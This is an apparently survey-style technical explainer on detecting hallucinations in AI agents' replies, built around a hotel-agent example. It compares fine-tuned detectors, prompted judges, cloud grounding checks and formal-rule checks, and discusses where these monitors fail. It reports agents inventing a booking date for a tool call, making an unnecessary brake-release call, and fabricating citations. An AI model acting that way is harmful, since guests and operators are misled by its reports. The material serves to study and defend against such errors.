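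People had labelled too few errors of this kind to train a model on, and most of those were in test sets. MiniCheck therefore created its own training examples, mainly by removing evidence. In one method, GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together. For "the refund is half the price", these might be "the guest paid €200" and "the hotel is returning €100". GPT-4 then writes a document that includes the sentences for all the facts, and this document and the claim form a supported pair. Rewriting the document without one of the sentences gives an unsupported pair, which GPT-4 checks and discards if the remaining information still supports the fact.

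The other method starts from a real document. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, and software deletes the passage's sentences one at a time. After each deletion, a model checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports.

Both methods can pair the same claim with a document that supports it and with one that doesn't. A detector therefore can't do well just by learning what false claims tend to sound like.

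The best version of MiniCheck is also a Flan-T5 with 770 million parameters. Its developers trained it on 14,000 of these synthetic pairs and 21,000 pairs from ANLI, and it averaged 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. It scored 13 points higher than the Flan-T5 trained on ANLI alone, which is good evidence that the choice of training data caused the improvement.

### HalluGuard from web page to verdict

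MiniCheck returns a score without a reason, which is a problem for a bank that has to explain its decisions. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, describe a detector that gives both a verdict and a justification, and is small enough to run on a company's own machines. Bergeron works at Banque de Luxembourg. The starting point was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and the training examples needed no human labels:

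1. Bergeron and colleagues sampled 250,000 English documents from FineWeb, a large public collection of web text. After they removed unsafe, low-quality, very short and duplicate texts, 86,024 remained.
2. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each document in one of 18 styles, such as a letter, an interview or a meeting summary, so that the detector would see more than web prose.
3. The same Llama model wrote one claim per document. Half of the claims were supported, a quarter contradicted the document, and a quarter added something the document couldn't confirm.
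4. Two models, Qwen3-32B and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B, each read the document and the claim and produced some reasoning, a verdict and a justification. The larger model's response became the preferred one and the smaller model's the rejected one.
5. The team dropped cases where Qwen3-32B's verdict didn't match the claim's intended label. They then kept only those where two further judges, Llama-3.3-70B again and Mistral Large 2, both chose the larger model's response. This left 75,360 examples.

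Two language experts checked the assumption that the larger model's responses are better by comparing 100 pairs without knowing which model had written which response. They agreed on 75 pairs and preferred the larger model's response in 71 of those.

The training method was odds ratio preference optimisation, or ORPO. It makes the preferred response more likely and adds a penalty if the rejected response is nearly as likely:

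L = L(preferred) + λ × log(1 + odds(rejected) / odds(preferred))

odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y))

L(preferred) is the ordinary loss for training the model to write the preferred response, P(y) is the average probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the model assigns to response y, and λ is the weight of the penalty, 0.1 here. If P is 0.6 for the preferred response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the logarithm is about 0.51. Lowering P for the rejected response to 0.2 reduces the logarithm to about 0.15. MiniCheck's loss trains the model only on the label, while ORPO also trains it on the reasoning and the justification. Training took 16 hours on one GPU.

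For the hotel's cancellation claim, HalluGuard should write its reasoning, return the verdict "hallucinated" and cite the 48-hour rule in the policy. GPT-4o rated HalluGuard's justifications almost as highly as Qwen3-32B's (4.36 versus 4.41 out of 5 for relevance). But a good justification, like a prompted judge's explanation, is only weak evidence that the verdict is correct.

### What the fine-tuning added

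Bergeron and colleagues tested HalluGuard on LLM-AggreFact, which had grown to eleven datasets with the addition of RAGTruth, and compared it with two larger fine-tuned detectors, MiniCheck 7B and Granite Guardian 3.3. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, Bespoke Labs trained MiniCheck 7B on synthetic data from Llama-3.1-405B. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, an 8B model, gives yes-or-no verdicts with optional written reasoning. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

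| Checker | RAGTruth | Average of 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before fine-tuning | 83.7 | 73.8 |
| HalluGuard (4B) | 84.0 | 75.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 84.0 | 77.4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 82.2 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 85.9 | 77.6 |

HalluGuard scored 84.0% on RAGTruth, matching MiniCheck 7B with roughly half the parameters. But Qwen3-4B already scored 83.7% with the same prompt before this training, so training added 0.3 points. Training raised the average across eleven datasets by 1.9 points, and nearly all of that gain came from two of them. The score rose 11.2 points on WiCE, which compares Wikipedia statements with their cited sources, and 8.8 on ClaimVerify, which tests answers from search engines. It fell on five of the eleven datasets. The RAGTruth result shows that a 4B model can detect unsupported claims, but it is weak evidence for the training method.

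Bergeron and colleagues also tried training on the preferred responses alone, and the average dropped to 48.1%. They take this as proof that preference tuning is important. However, 48.1% is worse than guessing, and their scoring counts any response in the wrong format as an error, so much of the drop may come from broken formatting rather than bad judgement. Their evidence that reasoning helps is more convincing. With the written reasoning switched off, HalluGuard lost 8.1 points on average and 21.8 on RAGTruth.

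The RAGTruth result breaks down into 984 unsupported claims caught, 282 missed and 1,396 sound claims wrongly flagged. That is a recall of 78% and a false alarm rate of 9%. Precision is only 41%, because fewer than one claim in twelve in this dataset is unsupported. (These counts leave out 60 of the dataset's 16,371 claims. Counting those as errors gives exactly 84.0%, so they were probably responses in the wrong format.)

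### The decision models of 2026

Several newer systems have scored higher. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that decision models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard as of 15 November 2026. A decision model receives a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) contrasts this with a prompted judge, which generates a word even when the prompt limits it to a choice of a few.

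| System | RAGTruth | Average of 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Nimble-v4-max (Bespoke Labs, 27B) | 90.5 | 79.5 |
| Clef (Cloudflare, 27B) | 87.3 | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 (Perplexity, 27B) | 89.0 | 78.7 |
| Jev 1.13.0 (TypeSafe) | 87.0 | 78.7 |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | 89.2 | 78.5 |
| Nimble-v4 (Bespoke Labs, 9B) | 88.9 | 77.8 |
| GauntletScore (three models combined) | 87.8 | 79.5 |

At least some decision models are also fine-tuned. Bespoke Labs' model card *Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3* describes an earlier version of Nimble as a small set of parameters added to Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. Unlike HalluGuard, this earlier version accepts any multiple-choice or yes-or-no question about a text.

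Nimble-v4-max scores 6.5 points above HalluGuard and MiniCheck 7B on RAGTruth, but it is several times larger. The 9B Nimble-v4 is a fairer comparison with MiniCheck 7B, which it beats by 4.9 points on RAGTruth but by only 0.4 on average. The test labels are public, and Hobbs and Hinson point out that any system on the leaderboard may have been trained on them.

Hobbs and Hinson built GauntletScore, which their company sells, from two commercial decision models and a general-purpose frontier model. It counts a contradiction only if two of the three models agree on it. It averages 79.51% (95% interval 78.47% to 80.53%), which is level with Nimble-v4-max. On a sample of the claims, the frontier model alone, with a single instruction, scored 79.6% against 80.0% for the full system, a difference that isn't statistically significant. On this benchmark, a good prompted judge is about as accurate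 as the best specialised systems, so the main reasons to use a fine-tuned detector are its size and price.

A detector with higher balanced accuracy can also have lower precision. GauntletScore catches 90.8% of the unsupported claims in RAGTruth, far more than HalluGuard, but it wrongly flags 15.1% of the supported ones. That gives roughly 1,150 correct alarms and 2,280 false ones, a precision of 34% compared with HalluGuard's 41%. A hotel that sends every alarm to a member of staff might well prefer HalluGuard despite its lower balanced accuracy.

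Moving the threshold can change this balance. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) report seeing people keep the default of 0.5 without checking whether it suits their task, and warn that this can waste a lot of performance. To choose a better threshold, the hotel would need a set of its own replies labeled by its staff.

### What synthetic errors miss

Bergeron and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic claims may not capture the nuances of real hallucinations. Their instructions to Llama show one reason, because for contradictions they asked for a claim "identifiable as incorrect upon a quick read". An error that gets past a hotel's staff is usually harder to spot.

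AggreFact-CNN, one of the LLM-AggreFact datasets, contains summaries of news articles, many of them several sentences long. Hobbs and Hinson looked at the errors in this dataset that GauntletScore caught but one of its decision models missed. Most were single wrong details in an otherwise correct summary, such as two swapped sides or a wrong time. HalluGuard's score on this dataset fell from 64.9% before fine-tuning to 61.1% after, possibly because training on obvious errors made it less sensitive to subtle ones. The evidence is thin because the dataset has only 57 unsupported claims, and AI agents sorted the errors without a person checking them.

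Curation may have made the training examples even easier. The filters removed about 12% of the examples because the models disagreed with the intended label or with each other. Some of those must have been mislabelled, but the filters would also have removed examples with errors too subtle for Qwen3-32B to catch. The filters are also not very independent, since the Llama model that wrote the claims was one of the two final judges.

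Another weakness of HalluGuard's examples is that each document has only one claim, so a detector can lower its loss by learning how Llama phrases false statements, without comparing the claim with the document. MiniCheck's examples avoid this problem, but their contradictions come mainly from the ANLI pairs, because removing evidence usually leaves a claim unsupported rather than contradicted.

The sources in the training data also differ from those an agent uses. HalluGuard's 18 styles include product descriptions and film scripts but no tool logs or database records. A detector trained on prose may have had no training examples like the log entry that disproves the hotel agent's refund claim. Adding the hotel's corrected replies to the training data would address this more directly than generating more web pages, although the hotel will collect them slowly if its agent makes few mistakes.

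### Marking the unsupported words

A detector that judges a sentence as a whole doesn't show which part is wrong. The MiniCheck paper lists this as a limitation of its models and suggests splitting the sentence into facts and checking each one.

A word-level detector locates the error directly. It takes the source and the reply as input and returns, for each token in the reply, the probability that it belongs to an unsupported passage. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss, averaged over tokens instead of pairs. Software then joins neighbouring flagged tokens into a passage. In "the hotel has paid a full refund", the detector should mark "has paid" and "full". The labels take a lot of work to produce because a person has to mark the exact words. RAGTruth has such labels, as *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* notes, though LLM-AggreFact uses only one label per claim.

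These marks help staff correct the reply. Deleting the marked words automatically is riskier. If the detector marks only "full", the remaining sentence still falsely states that the hotel has paid a refund. Some faults also have no obvious word to mark. For example, "You can cancel free of charge" takes every word from the policy but omits the 48-hour condition.

False alarms accumulate across tokens as they do across claims, and a reply has far more tokens than claims. If a detector wrongly flagged one supported token in a thousand, each independently, it would flag at least one token in about 26% of fully supported 300-token replies. A real detector's mistakes tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be lower, but an operator who blocks every reply with a flagged token will still block many good ones. It is safer to act only on longer flagged passages or on very high probabilities.

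### Reading the model's internal activations

These detectors need only text, but others examine the agent's model as it generates an answer. Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which may show signs of an error that are not visible in the finished sentence. Developers can train a small classifier on activations from labelled answers, or calculate a score from the model's internals with a fixed formula.

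Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUGUARD*, take the formula route. Their method has nothing to do with the 4B detector by Bergeron and colleagues except the name. It starts from a simple inequality. Let u* represent the meaning of the correct answer, u the meaning of the model's answer, and E[u] the average over many answers the model could have given. Then

‖u* − u‖ ≤ ‖u* − E[u]‖ + ‖u − E[u]‖

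The distance ‖u* − E[u]‖ is large when the model is wrong on average, for example because it learned the wrong cancellation deadline. The distance ‖u − E[u]‖ is large when one answer differs greatly from what the model usually produces, for example because a step in its reasoning went wrong. Asking the same question many times can reveal only the second kind of error.

Nobody knows u* while the agent is running, so Zeng and colleagues replace both distances with quantities they can calculate from the model:

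score = det(K) + log σ_max − log κ²

K is a matrix based on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly two inputs would change the model's parameters in training. Its determinant, det(K), is meant to reflect how well the model can represent the right answer. The number κ is the ratio of K's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and a high value means that small disturbances have large effects. The number σ_max is the most that a single generation step can amplify a disturbance. High values of σ_max and κ both indicate instability, yet one raises the score and the other lowers it. This is puzzling, and the test results support the method better than its derivation does.

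On RAGTruth, with answers from the open model QwQ-32B, the score reached a ROC AUC of 84.6%. Another method that reads internal states, Inside, reached 77.7%, and SelfCheckGPT reached 65.8%. The 84.6% is not comparable with the other HalluGuard's 84.0%, which is a balanced accuracy based on human labels. Zeng and colleagues instead labelled answers as hallucinated or not by their word overlap with a reference answer. When a language model did the labelling, the ROC AUC fell to 71.8%.

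A method like this needs the weights of the model that wrote the answer and the ability to run calculations inside it. All nine models in the experiments have downloadable weights. A hotel that rents a closed model and receives only text can't use the score at all. If the provider also returns the probability of each token, the hotel can at least calculate the average uncertainty of a reply with T tokens:

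U = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given the tokens before it)

This measure is closely related to perplexity, and it reached 73.9% in the same QwQ-32B test. The hotel could also run the finished reply through an open model and read that model's activations. However, those activations would show how the open model processes the text, which may differ from how the agent produced it.

*FACTUM* (2026) uses a model's internal signals to detect false citations, where an answer cites a source that doesn't support it. It combines several measurements of the model's internal pathways using simple classifiers, such as logistic regression. The best ROC AUC was 0.737. With an 8B model, precision rose from 0.201 for an earlier method to 0.334, so about two of every three flagged citations were still false alarms. Such a detector could help decide which answers need a closer check, but on its own it would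 block too many good citations.

### Training the agent to admit uncertainty

Developers can also fine-tune the agent itself to say "I don't know", so that fewer errors reach the guardrail. One way is to change the reward during training so that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and an admission of uncertainty earns 0. An agent that is right with probability p can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only if p > k / (1 + k). With k = 0, it loses nothing by guessing, while with k = 3 it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. This training helps little if the agent has confidently misread the refund log. Better agents also still need a guardrail. According to Hobbs and Hinson, GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, had a hallucination rate of 5.6% on Vectara's leaderboard in late October 2026. The latest models from Anthropic, Google,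 OpenAI and xAI all did worse, at 6.5% to 19.2%. The leaderboard doesn't isolate the effect of training models to admit uncertainty.

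## Checking claims against retrieved evidence

Checking a claim against a source requires having the right source. Most test datasets described so far pair every claim with its document, but a live guardrail may have to find one relevant paragraph among thousands. This takes extra steps before and after the verdict, and each can introduce errors.

### From a reply to a decision

Suppose the hotel's agent writes: "Our cancellation policy is very generous. You can cancel free of charge up to 24 hours before arrival, and early check-in is free. Would you like to book another stay?" A typical pipeline has five steps:

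1. Split the reply into claims that make sense on their own, such as "Guests of this hotel can cancel free of charge up to 24 hours before arrival".
2. Drop whatever nobody can check. "Very generous" is an opinion, and the last sentence is a question.
3. Search the hotel's documents for passages relevant to each remaining claim. For the first claim, the search should find the policy's 48-hour rule.
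4. Compare each claim with its passages, using a prompted judge or a fine-tuned detector. The policy contradicts the 24-hour claim and doesn't mention early check-in.
5. Combine the verdicts into a decision, such as blocking the reply or correcting the deadline and deleting the promise about check-in.

For step 3, many systems convert every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and keep the vectors in a vector store. They convert the claim in the same way and return the passages whose vectors are most similar to it. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the claim's vector c and the passage's vector p:

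similarity(c, p) = (c · p) / (‖c‖ × ‖p‖)

A claim about 24 hours and a rule about 48 hours score as very similar because they are about the same subject. This is useful, since the check has to find passages that contradict a claim as well as those that support it. But high similarity is not evidence of support, so step 4 needs a separate model.

Retrieval also lets a small model check long documents. *ORION Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) retrieves passages for each claim and passes them to an entailment model that can read only 512 tokens at a time. On whole responses from RAGTruth, the method reached an F1 of 0.83, similar to that of methods trained on that dataset.

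### Splitting a reply without changing its meaning

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a tool that splits text into claims. For each sentence, a language model first removes unverifiable content. It then looks for ambiguity, such as a "they" that could refer to two companies, and tries to resolve it from the surrounding text. Finally, it writes separate claims, with any context it has added in square brackets.

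They compared Claimify with three other splitters on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, using GPT-4o for all four. The table gives percentages.

| Splitter | Claims that follow from the original text | Checkable details covered | Sentences without facts correctly skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| VeriScore | 99.2 | 56.1 | 97.9 |
| SAFE | 96.6 | 87.4 | 6.5 |
| DnD | 89.1 | 92.2 | 2.7 |

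A guardrail built on VeriScore would leave almost half of the details in these answers unchecked, however good its judge. SAFE and DnD extract too many claims, drawing them from nearly every sentence, including ones with no facts. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that treating examples and hypotheticals as claims can unfairly penalise an answer.

If Claimify can't resolve an ambiguity in a sentence, it leaves out the whole sentence. That is reasonable in a study of claim quality, but a guardrail that did the same could let the most ambiguous sentences through unchecked. It would be better to flag them.

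Missing context can also change a verdict. "Guests can cancel free of charge up to 48 hours before arrival" may be true of standard bookings but false of discounted ones. Metropolitansky and Larson measured this by checking each claim twice with Google Search, once as extracted and once with all its context restored. The verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 11.9% to 13.0% of the other splitters'. Some of these changes may reflect different search results, since each version had its own search.

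Splitting a claim can also lose the connection between its facts. "You get half your money back because you cancelled late" contains two facts and gives one as the reason for the other, but checking only the two facts leaves that reason unchecked. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses a separate prompt to check that the extracted claims stand alone and preserve such relationships. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) instead scores the evidence for each piece against the full original claim.

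Splitting a claim into pieces, even carefully, helps only if each piece gets its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised balanced accuracy by 4.9 points on one dataset when the evidence matched each piece. When every piece came with the same evidence for the whole claim, splitting made almost no difference there. On another dataset, adding pieces without matching evidence lowered it by 5.2 points.

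### Reusing the agent's passages or searching again

A guardrail can compare the reply with the passages the agent has already retrieved, or it can run a new search. Reusing the passages saves a search and tests whether the reply is faithful to them, so it will catch an agent that read "48 hours" and wrote "24 hours".

If an agent retrieves last year's policy and accurately repeats its 24-hour deadline, a check against that document will pass the reply even if the deadline has since changed. A new search could find the current policy, as well as evidence on claims the agent made from memory. The search is less likely to help if it sends a similar query to the same document store, because it will probably return the same old policy. Searching only current policies would be safer.

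When an agent writes long research reports, the checker may run a new search of the open web. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking a report against its own citations isn't enough, since some claims have no citation and a cited source may be outdated or cherry-picked. Its checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context and then searches Google with several queries. It summarises the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about details missing from the summaries. It keeps searching until it has enough evidence or its budget runs out, then labels the claim "supported", "contradictory" or "inconclusive".

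DeepFact-Eval was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE's full pipeline, which also searches the web but relies on short snippets. The comparison may favor DeepFact-Eval, because checking agents proposed corrections to the benchmark's labels before Huang and colleagues scored the agents. However, the corrections had to pass an audit, and they were worth seeking because specialists with PhD-level training, working alone on reports in their own fields, judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing the agents' evidence.

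A hotel seldom needs the open web, which is full of other hotels' cancellation policies.

### Combining the verdicts

The simplest rule blocks a reply if any claim fails. The earlier result, that a 2% false alarm rate per claim stops about 33% of sound 20-claim replies, assumes that the search always finds the right passage. If the search misses the passage for 5% of true claims, and the check treats unmentioned claims as faults, then

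false alarm rate per claim = 1 − (0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.069

P(false alarm for 20 claims) = 1 − (0.95 × 0.98)²⁰ ≈ 0.76

The operator could instead block only replies with at least two flagged claims. With a perfect search, this would cut the 33% to about 6%, but it would also let through most replies with a single error, such as the wrong cancellation deadline.

A guardrail should probably treat contradictions differently from claims the evidence doesn't mention. The hotel could block a reply that contradicts its policy, but delete a promise the policy doesn't mention or refer it to staff. But if the check blocks only contradictions and the search misses the 48-hour rule, the check will treat the wrong deadline as unmentioned and won't block it.

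Passages can also disagree. MiniCheck accepts a claim if a single document supports it, so it would accept the 24-hour claim if an old policy supporting it were still in the store. An operator can avoid this by ranking the sources so that a contradiction in the current policy outweighs support from anywhere else.

### OpenAI's hallucination check

OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* documents a ready-made check of this kind. A developer uploads reference documents to a vector store and chooses a model to check replies against them. The model searches the store for evidence on the reply's factual claims, ignores opinions and questions, and returns a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1. OpenAI suggests an initial threshold of 0.7. If the checking model's output is malformed, the check records an error but doesn't flag the reply, so blocking the reply in that case requires extra code.

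OpenAI tested the check on 300 statements about Microsoft, Oracle and Ford, using 15 of the companies' SEC filings as evidence. Half of the statements contained claims that the filings contradicted or didn't support at all. The other half were supported or contained nothing to check.

| Model | ROC AUC | Precision at 95% recall | Median time | Time within which 95% of checks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
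| GPT-5 | 0.854 | 0.670 | 34 s | 526 s |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.934 | 0.770 | 23 s | 59 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.870 | 0.785 | 7 s | 33 s |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.876 | 0.789 | 7 s | 43 s |

GPT-5-mini had the highest AUC, but GPT-4.1-mini had better precision at 95% recall and took less than a third of the time. Because half of the statements were hallucinated, the false alarm rate follows directly from precision and recall:

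false alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

Catching nearly all the hallucinations would mean flagging about 25% of the sound statements with GPT-4.1-mini (0.95 × 0.211 / 0.789) and about 28% with GPT-5-mini. Precision would also be lower than in the table on live traffic where hallucinations are rarer.

OpenAI then repeated the test with smaller and larger stores. The two largest also contained financial documents from other sources. The table gives ROC AUC.

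| Model | 1 MB | 3 MB | 11 MB | 105 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.847 | 0.854 | 0.814 | 0.866 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.909 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.907 | 0.870 | 0.846 | 0.837 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.914 | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.802 |

OpenAI attributes the decline to irrelevant documents, because the search returns passages that are similar in meaning to the claim but may have no bearing on it. With 300 statements, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so GPT-5's changes may be due to chance. GPT-4.1-mini's fall from 0.914 to 0.802 is too large to be due to chance. GPT-4.1-mini lost more between 11 and 105 MB than between 1 and 11 MB, although OpenAI describes the effect as less severe beyond 11 MB. A hotel that uses this check should keep its store small and leave out documents unrelated to guests' questions.

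All four models date from 2025, so the table is a poor guide to what a current model would score. Newer models probably judge the retrieved passages better, but they still depend on the search to find the right ones.

### Cloud services that compare a reply with its sources

The three largest cloud providers sell checks that measure how well a reply agrees with its sources. The developer supplies the sources for each check, so the service can't compensate for a failed search.

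Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that treats each sentence as one claim and returns a support score for the whole reply, with citations for each supported sentence. The service doesn't check sentences such as "Here is what I found". It treats a partly true sentence as unsupported. In one example, *Titanic* starred Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio in the sources, so "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation. Google Cloud reports a response time of under 500 milliseconds, far shorter than the median times in OpenAI's test.

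The support score is roughly the fraction of claims that the sources support, so a high score can hide a serious error in a long reply. If 19 of 20 sentences are correct and the other promises a refund the guest won't get, the fraction is still 0.95. The service can also return a score for each sentence, and an operator who wants to catch single errors should use those.

*Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes an AWS check that gives each reply one score for grounding and another for relevance. If a user asks for the capital of Japan and the reply correctly names the capital of the UK, the reply is grounded but irrelevant. The default setting, Classic, lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. A newer setting, Standard, allows for both. Because the two settings can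 score the same reply differently, AWS advises developers to retest their thresholds before switching.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a service that can also rewrite the reply to match its sources, a feature still in preview. In one of Microsoft's examples, the reply gives an interest rate of 5%, while the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The corrected reply gives the rate as 4.5% but omits the date. If the rate has changed since then, the corrected reply is still wrong but now appears to be supported by a source.

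Independent tests of these services are hard to find. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tested all three, but Blue Guardrails sells a competing tool and created the benchmark. Seven language models used official medicines documents to answer 69 questions from healthcare professionals, and people marked the hallucinations in the 483 answers. Six existing tools, including the three cloud services, correctly classified between 53.6% and 62.3% of the answers, with AWS the highest. Blue Guardrails scored its own tool at 94.4%.

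About 45% of the answers should have been flagged, so a tool that never flagged anything would have been right about 55% of the time. The weakest of the six tools, from Vectara, was right slightly less often. Blue Guardrails had set the thresholds for Vectara, AWS and a third tool to maximise F1, which may have lowered their accuracy. Microsoft's service couldn't process the longest documents, so its result covers only 294 answers.

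Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index*, a second vendor's comparison, also ranks the vendor's own tool first, at 0.77, with MiniCheck at 0.75 and Microsoft's service at 0.65. The vendors' first places deserve little weight, but the low scores on the medicines questions are a good reason for the hotel to test a service on the hotel's own replies before relying on it.

### Translating a policy into formal rules

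A written policy can also become a set of logical rules that a program checks exactly. Amazon sells such a service, Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* defines a policy in this service as a set of rules, variables and optional custom types. The hotel's policy might need two variables and one rule:

free_cancellation ⇔ hours_before_arrival ≥ 48

The agent's reply would become

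hours_before_arrival ≥ 24 ⇒ free_cancellation

A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical formulas, can then look for a case where the reply and the policy conflict. A cancellation 30 hours before arrival, for example, would be free according to the reply but not according to the policy. Staff can see from this counterexample what is wrong, which they couldn't see from a detector's probability.

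According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service extracts rules and variables from a document the developer uploads, and reports how accurately they represent it. The developer then corrects and tests the rules before using them. The service returns findings but doesn't block anything itself, so the developer's own software has to act on them.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees". These apply only after language models have translated the policy and the reply into logic, and AWS acknowledges that accuracy depends on this translation. A "valid" verdict also covers only what the policy's variables capture. In AWS's example, the service might accept "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether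 the note is genuine. Similarly, a promise of free cancellation on a non-refundable booking could pass if the hotel's rules have no variable for non-refundable rates.

Translation errors can be common. *FOL-Proof* (2026) tested language models' translations of text into logic on four datasets. Between 66.1% and 73.6% of translations matched the reference on three datasets, but only 23.1% did on the fourth, which was deliberately harder. Software couldn't read 1,288 of the 3,000 translations on the harder dataset because they were malformed. These aren't error rates for Amazon's service, which compares translations from several models and can report that a text is ambiguous. FOL-Proof's own checker agreed with the reference about which translations were right in at least 99.7% of cases on every dataset, so automatic screening may remove many bad translations before they affect a verdict.

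Some policies are unsuitable for this method, however good the translation is. A cancellation deadline is a much better candidate than a rule such as "respond as soon as possible" or "prioritize customer satisfaction". *interwhen* (2026), which turns written policies into checking code, gives these two rules as examples that are hard to check reliably.

### When the evidence is at fault

A check can apply its evidence correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion if the evidence is incomplete. For example, a strict check on a hotel's agent may flag a true claim because the hotel never wrote it down. Raising the threshold for flagging may let that claim pass, but it will let false claims through too. Adding the missing sentence to the hotel's documents fixes the cause of the error.

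Outdated evidence can be more harmful because it leads the check to approve errors. Microsoft advises developers to keep their sources current. It would help to replace old policies instead of adding new ones beside them, and to date each document so the search can filter by date.

Irrelevant evidence can appear to support a claim. Suppose the hotel's documents also say that guests can cancel the airport shuttle free of charge up to 24 hours before arrival. A search for the agent's claim might rank this sentence first because the wording is similar. If the splitter has shortened the claim to "free cancellation up to 24 hours before arrival", the judge may well accept the claim.

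Recent models also fail when the evidence is incomplete. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive that holds 4,772 documents dated 1920. The search tool returned at most 20 documents and reported "Found 20 document(s)", without mentioning the limit. A verifier that sees only this output has no reason to reject the answer that the archive holds exactly 20 documents from 1920.

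Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on omissions like this one and gave each to three language-model verifiers. The verifiers accepted the false answers all 90 times, but rejected them all 90 times when the tool's output included the missing information.

Jeffries also tested the verifiers on 46 false answers written by agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, varying both the evidence and the question. The table shows how often the verifiers accepted these answers.

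| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

When asked whether a claim was supported, verifiers could ignore facts outside the tool's output. Asking whether the claim was correct made a difference only once they had those facts. The hotel should therefore ask its judge to look for contradictions anywhere in the evidence, as well as for a passage that supports the claim. The test included only false answers, so it doesn't show how many true ones the stricter question would reject.

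Evidence can also be deliberately false, especially on the open web. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) includes a prompt for checking documents before an agent relies on them. The checker has to search for other sources that confirm a document's central claim, and it must not call the claim false merely because it is unfamiliar. This check suits public facts, but a hotel's internal policy may have no second source, so the hotel has to control who can edit it.

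### Citations that exist and citations that support a claim

Air Canada's chatbot gave an answer that linked to a real page contradicting it, so a check that only tests whether links work would have passed the answer.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses cited by the systems it tested were fabricated. It also cites a benchmark that tests whether cited pages support the claims they are cited for. Accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Such scores overstate reliability if they leave out addresses that don't exist. If 13% of a system's addresses were fabricated and 94% of the rest supported their claims, only about 82% of all its citations would support their claims.

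Ordinary code can test whether a cited address works, so this is an easy first step. Testing whether the source supports the claim requires the relevant passage and a judge or detector to compare the two. The source also has to be reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that no current benchmark tests the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the source's reliability.

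## Checking tool calls and reports of completed actions

A guest asks the hotel's agent whether it has a double room for two nights, but doesn't give a date. The agent should ask for one, but it calls the availability tool with 14 August instead. The tool returns a real result of one room at €180 a night, and the agent tells the guest that a double room is available at that price. The reply matches the tool result, so a check that compares the two will pass it, even though the guest wanted a room in October.

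The error is in the tool call, so a guardrail has to examine the trajectory to find it, preferably before the call runs.

### Finding the step that went wrong

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find the step that led an agent to a wrong answer. It sorts these errors into five categories, each illustrated here with an example from its test set.

| Category | What happened |
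|---|---|
| Planning | The agent guessed in its plan that Elsevier had published a paper, which biased its later searches |
| Retrieval | The agent relied on a misleading search snippet that Sweden won no bronze medals at the 1956 Summer Olympics (it won six) |
| Reasoning | The agent calculated a decimal correctly, then converted it to the wrong fraction |
| Human interaction | The agent accepted a user's claim that a rockhopper penguin was a king penguin |
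| Tool use | The agent made an unnecessary call to release a vehicle's brake pedal |

The invented arrival date would be a tool-use error, because it is an incorrect argument.

When a trajectory contains several errors, Liu and colleagues blame the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer. If τ is the trajectory, y(τ) its answer, y* the right answer and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ the trajectory rerun from a corrected step t, then

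responsible step = the smallest t for which y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y*

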